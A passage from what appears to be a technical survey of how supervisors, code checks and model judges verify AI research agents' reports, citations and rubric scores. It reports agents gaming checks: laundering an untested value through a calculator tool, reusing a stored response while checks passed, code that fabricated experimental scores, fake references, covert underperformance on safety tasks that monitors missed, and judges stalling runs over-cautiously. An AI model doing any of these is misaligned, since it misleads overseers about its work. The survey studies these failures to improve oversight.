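In another test, the plan did not say whether a classifier should aim for accuracy or for recall, the share of relevant cases it finds. Codex asked the user first when the reviews were in place, but without them it chose accuracy and mentioned this assumption only in its final response. A third test required a live check of an online service. All four checks passed, but the program had reused a stored response instead of contacting the service. This was reported only in the run with reviews.

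In all five tests, the reviews led Codex to raise a problem it otherwise missed or mentioned too late. But Sun and colleagues ran each test only once with the reviews and once without, and adapted all five from known failures. Codex also reviewed its own work, with prompts and tools to guide it, so the tests don't show how well an independent supervisor would do.

They also don't show how often such reviews raise false alarms. To measure this, the team gave three models records of real programming sessions, half of which contained a decision that the user should have checked. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of those sessions but also 84% of the others, so its warnings carried little information. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, so it raised fewer false alarms but missed almost half of the important decisions. The team used its own method, in which a program first groups each request with the actions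 and responses that followed.

Giving the models more of the record would not have solved the problem. In a related test on 100 sessions, each model failed on more than half, and in every failure the relevant events were already in its input. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) likewise reports that the company's monitors mostly missed quietly poor work. thezvi quotes it at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

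### Checks that ordinary code can make

Some checks don't need a language model. In *DREAMS*, the agent that Wang and colleagues call the supervisor writes the plan and assigns the work, but does not grade the other agents. Each step of the plan names the agent responsible and the tool that agent must call. If the step ends in a report, the plan also lists the quantities the report must contain.

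When the agent finishes a step, ordinary code checks that it called the required tool. For a report, the code also checks that every required quantity is present and matches the stored result the report cites. Persuasive prose has no effect on these checks. If anything is missing or doesn't match, the code deletes the report, and the agent has to repeat the step after receiving an explanation of what went wrong.

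The matching works because every tool result gets a permanent identifier. To use an important value in a later call, an agent must supply the value and the identifier of its source. The tool runs only if code confirms that the source exists and the values are equal, so a call with an invented number fails because the number has no source identifier.

Matching values is not enough, however. In one run, a series of tests failed to show that a precision setting of 80 was high enough. The agent could not record 80 as a tested result, so it entered 80 into the calculator tool to get the same number back with a valid identifier. A language-model judge rejected the calculation because it produced nothing new, then rejected a second attempt that multiplied 80 by 1.0. During development, an agent had got a number through by adding zero. Code can confirm that 80 appears in the record, but a person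 or model also has to recognise that the record doesn't show 80 to be adequate.

*DREAMS* therefore uses model judges after the code checks. Before a tool runs, one judge checks each setting and, for some tools, another checks that the settings fit together. When a report arrives, another judge traces each number back through all the calculations behind it. These reviews can disagree. In the same run, a judge accepted the agent's argument for a setting that no test had established, and the report judge later rejected it. The agent had to run the missing test and repeat the main calculations, although the test showed that the original setting had been fine.

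Full checking used about 13 times as many input tokens as the version without it, but with full checking every essential step succeeded on the surface-chemistry problem. Wang and colleagues suggest the version without it for exploration, where someone will check the answer later, and full checking for final claims. The judge in use made seven errors on 145 test calls.

*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the review of a single tool call in a similar way. It lets an agent rehearse its calls in a simulation before making them for real, which is useful when a mistake could delete a file or send an email. Fixed rules check that the tool exists, that the call includes every required argument and no unsupported ones, and that each argument has the right type and format. A language model then checks whether the arguments make sense. For example, a tool that looks up share prices may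 need a stock symbol such as "AAPL". The company name "Apple Inc." would pass the fixed rules because it is also text, so the language model has to catch the error.

The rules caught every formal error in the team's test. The three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-nano and Qwen-2.5-7B, caught only 63% to 71% of the errors in meaning, though they didn't reject any correct arguments. All three are long out of date, and current models would probably do better.

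Gecko also checks whether the calls together completed the task. A judge model writes a checklist from the task, with items such as "the temp folder is created in document", compares it with the simulated results, and sends the agent feedback on what remains to be done. On a set of multi-step tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 61.0% of the time on its own and 72.0% with Gecko. Removing the checks on arguments lowered the success rate only to 70.5%, but removing the judge's feedback lowered it to 61.5%, almost the same as without Gecko.

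The four-day-week case has the same pattern. All five tool calls are valid, so a program that checked them one by one would find no errors. The problem is in the content of the last page and what the worker needs it for.

Research workers need the simulation less, because searching the web and opening pages rarely change anything. Zhang and colleagues let some read-only tools run for real, since a simulated database may not match the actual one. A supervisor can likewise let the worker's calls run and review them afterward.

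### Which items belong to code and which to a model

Code should check any item that a program can settle by counting, matching or comparing exact values, and a model should check items that require understanding a text. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses model judges only where a fixed check won't do. The judges answer narrow questions about specific things, and code always combines their answers.

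Code can also determine whether a question is necessary. In *GPUPhysBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on physics simulations, a model reads each agent's log to check whether the agent broke the rules by going online or running other agents in parallel. A program first scans the names of the tools in the log. If none of them could have started another agent, the model isn't given the question about parallel agents, which avoids a wrong answer.

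Simple checks can be effective. *Goal-Autopilot* (2026) describes a safeguard for agents that work unattended. In the tests, a 22-line program caught all three known fabrications. A model judge caught the same three but also blocked the other four runs, which the paper calls over-conservative stalls. The sample is tiny, and the paper notes that more varied goals would need a more elaborate program. It recommends the program for quick checks before a run and the model for diagnosing plans that look suspect.

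The items for the four-day-week case could be divided as follows.

| Item | Who decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The plan says that the worker will read the trials' own evaluations. | Model | Satisfied |
| The plan defines what counts as a measurement of output. | Model | Not satisfied |
| The worker opened at least three pages. | Code | Satisfied |
| For each trial, the worker opened a page that gives a measurement of output. | Model | Not satisfied |
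| The worker opened every page that the report cites. | Code | Satisfied |

The item on definitions could have prevented the mistake. The plan was to find trials that measured output, but it did not define what would count, which made it easier to accept a staff survey later. The last item uses the tool calls, but the code can check it only after the report is written, because it also needs the list of citations.

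Both code items pass even though the report will contain a false sentence. Code reliably answers narrow questions, and developers may be tempted to narrow a question until code can answer it. For example, a developer might replace the item about measurements with a search for the word "output" in each response. The response at step 5 would pass because the word appears in its statement that the company did not measure output.

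A better way to let code do more of the checking is to improve the record. *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce the results of machine-learning papers, has a model read through logs and saved files to trace every reported number to the run that produced it. *DREAMS* does much of this matching in code because its tools store each value under an identifier. A research worker's tools could likewise store every page under an identifier and require the worker to cite it. Code could then match each citation to a page the worker opened, and the model would only have to judge whether the page supports the claim.

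The developer must also decide what happens when a check crashes or returns nothing. In *DREAMS*, a technical fault in a check never blocks a run, so a crash can't hold up a long calculation. But *GPUPhysBench* passes a run only if all four of its checks return a passing verdict. The stricter rule is safer for a supervisor that decides whether to release a report, because otherwise a crash would have the same effect as a false pass.

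## Checking the report's claims against its sources

Suppose the software company in the four-day-week case had measured output and published a 5% rise. The worker could have written the same sentence, "Output at the software company rose during its trial", with the same citation. A supervisor that reads only the report would see identical text in both cases, so it would have no reason to pass one and fail the other. The sentence is plausible either way, and the supervisor would need to read the cited page to tell the two cases apart.

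A supervisor's knowledge from training is sometimes enough to make it doubt a claim about a well-known trial, but it helps little with research reports, because people mostly send worker models to search the web for things a model doesn't already know. Giving the supervisor the source doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Time to REFLECT* found that failures in the use of evidence are hard to detect.

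### What a reviewer misses without the files

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared reviews made with and without access to the files behind a paper. They had three coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code) each run experiments and write 39 computer-science papers. An automated reviewer then read only the papers. The three agents also reviewed all 117 papers, with read-only access to the code, logs and saved results, and were told to check every number in the tables against those results. Two of the researchers then inspected each paper and its files.

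| Agent that wrote the papers | Average score, paper only (out of 10) | Average score with the files | Papers that conflict with their files | Papers with fake references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

The last two columns come from the human inspection. In about 44 papers, the results or settings in the text conflicted with the files, which someone reading only the paper could not detect. A paper by Claude Code claimed results on 87 benchmarks, but its files supported only 20. A paper by Kimi Code reported figures that no experiment had produced. Its code contained the target results and generated each run's score by adding random variation to them.

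The paper-only reviewer nevertheless gave Claude Code's papers an average score slightly above the 5.42 average for human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Judging by the wording of its reviews, it recommended accepting 23 of the 117 papers. The human inspectors judged that none met the standard of a top conference.

Fake references are a partial exception, because a reviewer can look up a title without seeing the files. The category also includes real works cited with the wrong authors or other errors.

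The fall in scores could reflect differences between the reviewers as well as their access to the files. The paper-only reviewer used a different model and prompt from the others, and the others differed greatly in severity. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave 5.7. Kimi Code, with full access to the files, gave Claude Code's papers 6.2, higher than the paper-only reviewer did.

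A reviewer with access to the files may still not use them well. The paper that claimed 87 benchmarks scored 5.60 when reviewers didn't have the files and 5.33 when they did. The instructions made such a mismatch grounds for automatic rejection, but at least one of the three reviewers must have scored the paper above the rejection level.

### From the report to a verdict

A checker that takes the report one claim at a time has to compare each claim with its source. It first has to split the report into claims. A sentence can contain several, and one such as "It rose there too" is unclear without its context. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that Thomson Reuters uses to train models for legal, tax and news research. A language model reads each paragraph, with neighbouring sentences if the paragraph is short, and rewrites its factual content as single claims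 that make sense on their own. From the four-day-week report, it would extract "Output at the software company rose during its four-day-week trial."

Next, the checker matches each claim to a citation. *ResearcherBench* (2025) prompts the checker to accept a citation only if it directly follows the claim and otherwise to leave the source blank, so most claims in a paragraph with one citation at the end are left without a source. *ReportBench* (2025) uses a second prompt to collect factual statements without citations, leaving out opinions and common knowledge. The claim about the software company has its own citation, so it is easy to match.

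The checker then fetches the page. Reading long pages in full is expensive, so Han and colleagues' *DEER* benchmark, which has a claim checker as well as its 101 items, divides each page into passages of about 1,000 tokens and gives the model only the two most relevant to the claim. If the staff survey and the company's admission that it did not measure output were far apart on the page, the model might receive only the survey.

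The model then decides whether the page supports the claim. The software company's page only has a survey of staff opinion, so the right verdict is "not supported". The page doesn't contradict the claim, since output may have risen without anyone measuring it. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores degrees of support instead of yes or no. This helps when a page supports half of a claim, but here it would let a lenient judge give partial credit for the survey.

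Some claims have no citation of their own, so the checker has to trace them back to the earlier claims they depend on. The report's conclusion about all three trials depends on three earlier sentences, so it has to be checked against the pages they cite. Two of those pages support their part of the conclusion and the third does not, so the conclusion fails too. A checker that skipped this step would flag one sentence in the middle of the report and miss the conclusion, which is the part most readers will remember.

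### Three checkers compared

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) checks only claims that have citations. A model lists each statement with the web address it cites, and merges statements that cite the same page for the same fact. It then reads each cited page and labels the statement "support" or "not support". If a report has N pairs of statement and address, and the pages support S of them, its citation accuracy is S/N, or zero if it cites nothing. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. It also reports the average of S, which it calls the number of effective citations.

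Han and colleagues sort every claim into six types. Type A has its own citation, while types B and C rely on a citation elsewhere in the report. Types D and E, such as summaries and common knowledge, need no source. Type F needs a source but has none. The checker verifies types A, B and C. For each sentence s, a model identifies the earlier sentences k₁, k₂ and so on that s depends on, and the checker collects the candidate sources

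V(s) = C(s) ∪ C(k₁) ∪ C(k₂) ∪ …

where C(s) is the set of citations in s itself. Tracing a claim to the wrong page does limited harm, because the model still has to find support there before it passes the claim. Missing the right page can produce a false fail. On 131 uncited claims, tracing found about 74% of the citations that people had identified, and about 71% of the citations it returned were correct.

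Only 62.5% of the verifiable claims in the reports had their own citation. Han and colleagues estimate that tracing raised the share their checker could cover to about 91%. This estimate accounts for tracing errors, but not for claims missed earlier, during extraction. In a test on two reports, extraction missed about 9% of the claims that people had found.

Chen and colleagues compare each claim with all the documents cited in its paragraph. A claim earns 1 point if the documents establish it, 0.5 if they partly do, 0.1 if it has no citation, 0.05 if the documents are irrelevant and 0 if they contradict it. Before scoring, a second model checks whether claims that have already passed imply any of those with no citation or irrelevant documents. If they do, the implied claims earn the full point. The report's score is the average of its claims' scores.

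This method checks a claim against claims already verified, whereas Han and colleagues check it against the source pages. The method avoids rereading the pages, but one wrongly passed claim can cause others to pass wrongly too. For example, if the judge wrongly passed the sentence about the software company, the report's conclusion would also pass because it follows from three claims marked as verified.

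| Checker | Model | Comparison with people | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | On 100 pairs, matched 96% of "support" verdicts and 92% of "not support" verdicts | Uses the cheaper of two Google models with similar accuracy |
| Han and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 77.0% accuracy on 100 claims, and 88.5% on a set with deliberately altered claims | $0.95 per 1,000 claims |
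| Chen and colleagues | Several, matched to the difficulty of the task | Calibrated against experts' preferences | 32 Nvidia B200 chips, shared by all the judges used in training |

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable. People had marked 82 of Han and colleagues' 100 claims as supported and only five as unsupported, so a checker that always answered "supported" would have scored above 77%. Five unsupported claims are too few to show how often the checker misses one, so the team made false claims by changing numbers or reversing meanings in supported ones. These changes are probably easier to catch than the fault in the four-day-week report, where the cited page covers the right trial but reports a different measurement from the one claimed.

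Chen and colleagues could not repeat the expert review after every change to a judge, so they first screened new versions for consistency. Each judge scored the same answers several times, and the team compared how much its scores for the same answer varied with how much its scores differed between answers. They acknowledge that this screen removes erratic judges but does not establish that a judge agrees with experts. Together, the judges used about 6,400 of the 87,800 chip-hours spent on training the larger model, or 7%.

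The cost of checking depends largely on how much the model reads. Checking claims one at a time against whole pages cost Han and colleagues $12.84 per 1,000 claims. Grouping up to 20 claims that cite the same page cut this to $3.46 and raised F1 from 87 to 92 out of 100. Having the model read only selected passages cut the cost to $0.95 but returned F1 to 87.

The two reports in the extraction test contained 728 claims in total, so checking one report against whole pages, with grouping, would cost about $1.26. That is usually affordable for a supervisor reviewing a single report before release, but the cheapest method may be preferable for a benchmark that grades hundreds of reports.

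### Existence, support and coverage

A citation quality score can measure whether the cited works exist, whether they support the sentences that cite them, or how many of the report's claims the checker examined. A report can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Ordinary code can check whether a cited work exists. Chen and colleagues' program finds each work's identifier and looks it up in a database. All three citations in the four-day-week report would pass, including the bad one, because this check doesn't test whether a work supports the claim that cites it. During training, the smaller Thomson model improved more at adding citations than at choosing relevant ones. Uncited claims fell from about 13% to 1%, while claims with irrelevant citations fell only from about 19% to 14%.

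A worker can also raise its support score by citing less. The four-day-week report makes four claims about output, one for each trial and one in the conclusion. If each claim is in its own paragraph, the worker can raise its score by deleting the bad citation, even if it keeps the false sentence.

| Checker | Support score with the bad citation | Support score after deleting it | Claims that count towards the score |
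|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 2 of 3 (67%) | 2 of 2 (100%) | Falls from 3 to 2 |
| Han and colleagues | 2 of 4 (50%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | Falls from 4 to 3 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.54 | 0.55 | Stays at 4 |

The last row assumes that the judge calls the company's page irrelevant and the conclusion uncited. All three scores rise, although the report is still false and its reader can no longer check it. Han and colleagues partly offset this by separately measuring coverage, which is how many claims have a source. Coverage would fall from four out of four to three out of four. A supervisor should report coverage alongside support, and it should fail any claim that needs a source and has none.

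Counting effective citations gives models an incentive to cite more. In Du and colleagues' results, Google's research agent averaged 111 effective citations per report with 81% accuracy, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a search tool averaged fewer than 10 with 94%. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) argues that duplicate or poor sources can raise the count without making a report more informative. It also argues that judging citations one at a time is unfair to claims that combine several pages, because no single page contains the whole claim. *DeepResearch Bench II* replaced these citation measures with a check on whether the report contains the relevant facts.

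Chen and colleagues use a diversity score to discourage padding. The score is the number of different works cited divided by the sum of √n over those works, where n is how often the report cites each one. A report that cites one work four times scores 1/√4, or 0.5, while a report that cites four works once each scores 1.

### When the source is missing, changed or wrong

Han and colleagues use a separate "error" label when the checker can't open a cited page because of a dead link, a paywall or a human-verification check, and they measure what share of a report's references it could open. However, their main support score is the share of all verifiable claims that are supported, so a claim whose source is behind a paywall lowers the score as much as an unsupported one. This can penalise a worker for citing journal articles, which are often the best sources.

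A supervisor that decides whether to release a report should keep "could not check" separate from "not supported". When it cannot check a claim, it can ask the worker for a freely accessible copy of the source or refer the claim to a person. It should not accept the claim by default, because then citing an invented web address would be the easiest way to get a claim past it.

The trajectory contains what the worker received, so it can be used to check claims when a link is dead or a page has changed. If the software company rewrote its page after the worker's visit, the response at step 5 would still show whether the worker had reported the page faithfully. The live page shows whether a reader can confirm the sentence today. If the live page differs from the recorded response, the worker can cite an archived copy or add the date of its visit.

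The saved copy has to be the page itself rather than the worker's summary, because research agents often condense long documents before using them and can introduce errors when they do. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a model summarised an English court document about lay helpers for people without a lawyer. The model wrote that a court could let these helpers address it "in exceptional circumstances", but the document did not contain that condition. A supervisor that used the summary as evidence would have passed a report that repeated the error.

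A claim can also be supported by its source and still be false. Han and colleagues call their main measure "claim factuality", but it counts the claims that the cited pages support, so a worker that repeats a false page gets full marks. Their checker separately labels journals, official statistics and authoritative institutions as reliable, and personal blogs, social media posts and unverified forums as unreliable. These labels help to identify weak sources but not mistakes in good ones. They also don't settle how to treat a source with a stake in the claim, such as the software company, which has first-hand knowledge of its own trial but may want it to look like a success.

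Finding errors in a source requires evidence from elsewhere. *DeepFact* (2026) presents an agent that investigates each claim in several steps. On the paper's own benchmark, the agent's accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than that of SAFE, an established claim checker, and 14.3 points higher than that of GPTResearcher, a research agent adapted for the task. Because the benchmark's labels can be wrong, it includes a reason for each one so that others can challenge and correct it. A cheaper version of the agent can screen whole reports. For the four-day-week report, a developer could run a cheap check on every claim and reserve the full investigation for the three results the conclusion depends on.

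## Turning item verdicts into a weighted score

Once the supervisor has a verdict on every checklist item, ordinary code can combine the verdicts into a score. Suppose the checklist for the four-day-week question has five items.

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| The report gives the 40-firm trial's result for revenue per employee. | 5 |
| The report gives the council trial's result for cases closed. | 5 |
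| The report says that the 40-firm trial had no comparison group. | 3 |
| The report opens with a direct answer to the question. | 2 |
| FAULT: The report presents staff opinion as a measurement of output. | −5 |

Two workers answer the question. Report A satisfies all four positive items but presents the software company's staff survey as a rise in output. Report B describes the survey correctly but leaves out that the 40-firm trial had no comparison group.

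### The basic formula

*LifeSearch* gives each item i a weight wᵢ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. The verdict vᵢ is 1 if the report satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't. The report's score is

S = Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where Σ means the sum over all items on the checklist. Dividing by the total weight puts long and short checklists on the same scale. The people who set the weights also label each item "must have" or "nice to have". The judge receives these labels, but the formula ignores them, so missing a must-have item costs a report only that item's weight.

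On the four positive items alone, B scores 12/15, or 0.80, and A scores a perfect 1.00 despite its false claim.

Sharma and colleagues give partial credit by setting vᵢ to 0.5 when a report partially satisfies an item. Their weights run from −5 to 5, and weights of ±4 or ±5 mark mandatory items. When they counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" instead, the average score of Google's research agent fell from 0.68 to 0.62, and Perplexity's fell from 0.57 to 0.49. A developer who drops partial credit may therefore need to lower the pass mark.

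The formula also needs a rule for items the supervisor couldn't check. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents open-source grading software with a "cannot assess" verdict for these items. By default, the software removes the item from both sums, but a developer can choose to give partial credit or count the item as failed. Suppose the council's page won't open, so the supervisor can't confirm B's result. B then scores 7/10 (0.70) if the software removes the item, 9.5/15 (0.63) with half credit, and 7/15 (0.47) if the item counts as failed. Removing the item is fair to a worker whose source went offline, but it also lets a worker avoid a likely failure by citing a page that nobody can open.

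### Two ways to count a fault

Let P be the total weight of the positive items and F the total weight of the fault items, ignoring the minus signs. Let E be the weight of the positive items that the report satisfies, and L the weight of the faults it contains. In the example, P is 15 and F is 5.

Sharma and colleagues and Rao and Callison-Burch subtract the faults and divide by the positive total:

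subtraction score = (E − L) / P

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give credit for each fault that the report avoids, and divide by the total of all weights:

avoidance score = (E + F − L) / (P + F)

All the weights in their own datasets were positive, so their experiments didn't test how this formula treats faults.

| Report | E | L | Subtraction score | Avoidance score |
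|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 5 | 10/15 = 0.67 | 15/20 = 0.75 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 12/15 = 0.80 | 17/20 = 0.85 |
| A blank page | 0 | 0 | 0/15 = 0.00 | 5/20 = 0.25 |

Both formulas rank B above A, and they always rank reports on the same task in the same order. The avoidance score equals (P × subtraction score + F) / (P + F), and P and F are the same for every report on that task, so a report with a higher subtraction score always has a higher avoidance score.

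The choice of scoring method can change whether a report meets a fixed pass mark. If the developer requires 0.70, A fails under subtraction scoring but passes under avoidance scoring. On this checklist, a pass mark of 0.70 under subtraction is equivalent to 0.775 under avoidance. The equivalent mark would differ on a checklist with a different share of fault items.

The formulas can also disagree about which worker is better across several tasks. B leads A by 0.13 under subtraction but only 0.10 under avoidance. If A's worker leads by 0.12 on a second task with no fault items, B's worker has the higher average under subtraction, but A's worker does under avoidance.

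Subtracting points for faults can produce a negative score, which Rao and Callison-Burch's software raises to zero. This keeps scores between 0 and 1, but a report full of serious faults then gets the same score as a blank page. *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for operational planning, keeps negative scores because a floor at zero would hide the behaviour that fault items are meant to detect.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) also keeps negative scores when it grades answers to the *DRACO* questions. It scores each item on a scale instead of giving a yes/no verdict. In its worked example, two positive items earn 50 of a possible 60 points and one fault takes off 30, so the answer scores 20/60, or 33%. Negative scores matter especially for *DRACO* because its 500-point penalty for dangerous medical advice can exceed everything a report earns, and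 much of that penalty would have no effect if scores stopped at zero.

### What a total hides

Points for minor items can offset a serious fault. If the developer adds ten minor items worth one point each and A satisfies them all, its subtraction score rises from 0.67 to 0.80 (20/25). A now passes, although its claim about the software company is still false.

In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give an example in which, with equal weights, a wrong answer about the capital of France outscores the right one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests that, before grading anything, developers calculate the score of a report that fails one essential requirement and satisfies everything else. On the four-day-week checklist, a report that omits the council's result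 but is otherwise perfect loses 5 of the 15 points and scores 0.67, just below a pass mark of 0.70. With the ten minor items added, it would score 20/25, or 0.80, and pass.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the problem by editing a small model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how a weighted checklist score changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the score by about 1 point, which is a rough estimate of the score's noise.

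| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped items | Grouped items with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

With the ordinary weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowered the score no more than rewording the answer did, while adding a name raised it by over 7 points. The other two columns show the paper's remedy, which sorts the items into a few groups and awards a group's combined weight only if the answer satisfies every positive item in it and avoids every fault. Grouping alone removed the reward for naming things but didn't increase the penalty for deleting the key advice. That penalty rose only when each group also had a failure clause, which voids the whole group if, for example, the answer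 delays urgent care.

The scores depend heavily on which items are grouped. If the developer groups the two trial results with the fault item, and the remaining two items with each other, A scores 5/20 (0.25) and B scores 15/20 (0.75). If the developer instead groups the two items on the 40-firm trial, puts the direct answer with the fault item, and leaves the council's result on its own, A scores 13/20 (0.65) and B scores only 12/20 (0.60), because B's one omission loses it all the credit for the 40-firm trial. A developer should therefore group items only if failing one makes the others worthless.

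Overlapping items also distort the total by crediting the same content more than once. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, on a question about longer opening hours, one answer explains both benefits and drawbacks. A less informative answer outscores it because its single recommendation satisfies three overlapping items. The total does not show this repeated credit.

A checklist can also consist mostly of items that check whether the report mentions something. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 items from 500 medical and science checklists. Items that reward an answer for containing something held 90.2% of the weight, while items that require the judge to verify a fact, or that forbid something, held 8.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with checklists written by doctors, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. A high total on such a checklist mostly means that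 the report has broad coverage, which becomes a bigger problem when a worker trains on the score.

In some benchmarks, failing an essential item overrides the total score. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) caps the score, for example at 0.60, and *KWBench* (2026) reduces it to zero.

### Weights from a model, and scores relative to another report

Du and colleagues have the judge model set the weights in RACE, the part of *DeepResearch Bench* that grades report quality. RACE starts from four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. For each task, the judge proposes weights for these dimensions several times, and RACE averages the proposals. The judge then writes items for each dimension and gives them weights that add up to 1 within that dimension. An item's final weight uᵢ is its own weight times its dimension's weight. For example, if depth has a weight of 0.4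 and one of its items has a weight of 0.25, that item makes up 0.1 of the total.

Du and colleagues found that judges gave almost every report a high mark when they scored it alone. RACE therefore shows the judge a second report on the same question, the reference, and asks it to score both on every item. If sᵢ(R) is the score of report R on item i, the report's weighted total is

M(R) = Σ uᵢsᵢ(R)

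and its final score compares that total with the total of the reference report R₀:

RACE score = M(R) / (M(R) + M(R₀))

A report with the same total as the reference scores 0.50. One with a total of 8 against the reference's 9 scores 8/(8 + 9), or 0.47, and one with half the reference's total scores 0.33. A score just under 0.50 therefore means that the report did nearly as well as the reference, but it doesn't measure how good the reference is. If the reference on the four-day week contained the same false claim about the software company, a report could repeat the claim and still score 0.50.

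The choice of reference may also favour some workers. Du and colleagues took their references from Google's research agent, which then scored highest, with an average of 48.9 out of 100, compared with 47.0 for OpenAI's agent.

To find out which parts of RACE mattered, the team removed them one at a time and compared the scores with those of experts on 50 Chinese-language tasks. The full method scored 72.6 out of 100 on a combined measure of agreement. This fell to 68.2 without the reference and to 70.7 with one fixed list of items for all tasks. Without any weights, agreement was almost unchanged at 72.1.

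Better weights may help somewhat more. Yang and colleagues argue that a model struggles to assign numbers to a whole checklist at once, so they ask it which item in each pair matters more. They ask twice, once in each order, and count a preference only if both answers agree. Each comparison becomes a number aᵢⱼ, which is α (a fixed number above 1) if item i matters more than item j, 1/α if it matters less, and 1 if neither wins. They then choose weights whose ratios wᵢ/wⱼ come as close as possible to these numbers, using the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons. If α is 2 and one item beats two others that tie, the weights are 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25.

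The comparisons may be circular, as preferences between reports can be. If they are too inconsistent, the model repeats all of them, this time with its earlier answers and reasons included in the input. A checklist of K items needs K(K − 1) comparisons per round, which is 380 for 20 items, but the same weights then apply to every report on that question.

The team kept the items and verdicts the same and tested how often different weights gave the better of two answers the higher score. RubricBench is a general test, and ResearchQA consists of scholarly questions.

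| Source of the weights | RubricBench | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 77.1% | 58.3% |
| The model assigns numbers once | 77.8% | 58.9% |
| The model assigns numbers several times, as in RACE | 78.0% | 60.1% |
| Pairwise comparisons | 79.5% | 61.2% |

In all six tests, pairwise comparison beat equal weights by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. The true advantage may be smaller, because the team chose α and the limit on inconsistency separately for each test.

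*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found even smaller gains. It also kept the items and verdicts fixed, and started from weights that a model had assigned on a scale of 1 to 5. Three alternative ways of combining the verdicts raised accuracy by at most 0.3 points and lowered it by up to 1.7. The study didn't test equal weights, so weighting items differently could still have a small benefit over weighting them equally.

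All these experiments compared reports, and the choice of weights makes little difference to which one ranks higher. The weights can matter more when a supervisor decides whether to release a single report. With equal weights, A's false claim and B's missing caveat would lower their scores by the same amount, so both reports would score 3/4 by subtraction and pass at 0.70.

### The same checklist with two judges

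A weighted total can depend on which model gave the verdicts, even if it looks precise. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on *ResearcherBench*, which has 65 questions about AI research and 931 items weighted from 1 to 3. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, graded reports from three research agents, giving 5,586 verdicts.

| Agent | Average score from Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average score from Gemini 3 Flash |
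|---|---|---|
| Google's | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI's | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| xAI's | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Both judges ranked the agents in the same order, but Google's lead over OpenAI was statistically significant only with Claude's verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch tested the lead by randomly swapping the two agents' scores on each question, thousands of times, and counting how often the resulting gap was at least as large as the real one. With Claude's verdicts this happened only 0.3% of the time (p = 0.003), which is strong evidence of a real difference. With Gemini's it happened about 22% of the time (p = 0.219), so the lead could easily be luck. A developer who used only one judge would not have known that the conclusion depended on which judge they chose.

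The judges also often disagreed on individual questions, even though their overall rankings matched. They put all three agents in the same order on only 15 of the 65 questions and agreed on the best agent 57% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from guessing.

Gemini and Claude gave the same verdict on 78.5% of the items. In three-quarters of the disagreements, Gemini marked the item satisfied and Claude did not, which is why Gemini's averages are higher. With a pass mark of 0.70, OpenAI's average would pass with Gemini as the judge and fail with Claude. The judges agreed on 81% of the items with the highest weight and 74% of those with the lowest, so the disagreements were not limited to trivial items. Rao and Callison-Burch had no human verdicts to compare these with, so they could not tell whether Gemini was too lenient or Claude too strict.

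## How often the supervisor's verdicts are right

When two judges disagree about an item, only a reliable human verdict on that item can show which judge is wrong. Early tests of checklist grading didn't compare verdicts item by item. In *HelloBench*, Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer four to six yes/no questions about each long text and combined the answers into a weighted score. These scores correlated with human evaluation more closely than those from any other automatic method they compared. But total scores can match even when individual verdicts are wrong, as happened when Zhuge and colleagues tested their judge of coding agents.

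Two studies from May and June 2026 tested judges more directly, and their results seem to conflict. The best judge in one study was about as accurate as people, but the best judges in the other lowered their scores for a planted fault only about half the time.

### Verdicts on named items

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 cases that each pair one piece of work with one checklist item. The work is a research report in 1,615 cases, averaging about 7,100 tokens, and a coding agent's trajectory in the other 843, averaging about 49,400 tokens. Eighteen language models judged the cases. Two groups of people also labelled every case without seeing each other's verdicts or the models', and the team rechecked each case on which the two groups disagreed.

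The benchmark scores judges by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of satisfied items that a judge passes and the share of unsatisfied items that it fails. A judge's overall score is the mean of its balanced accuracy across four categories of item. Plain accuracy would be misleading in the coding cases, where people marked 698 of the 843 items as satisfied. A judge that always answered "satisfied" would be right 83% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

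| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories |
|---|---|---|
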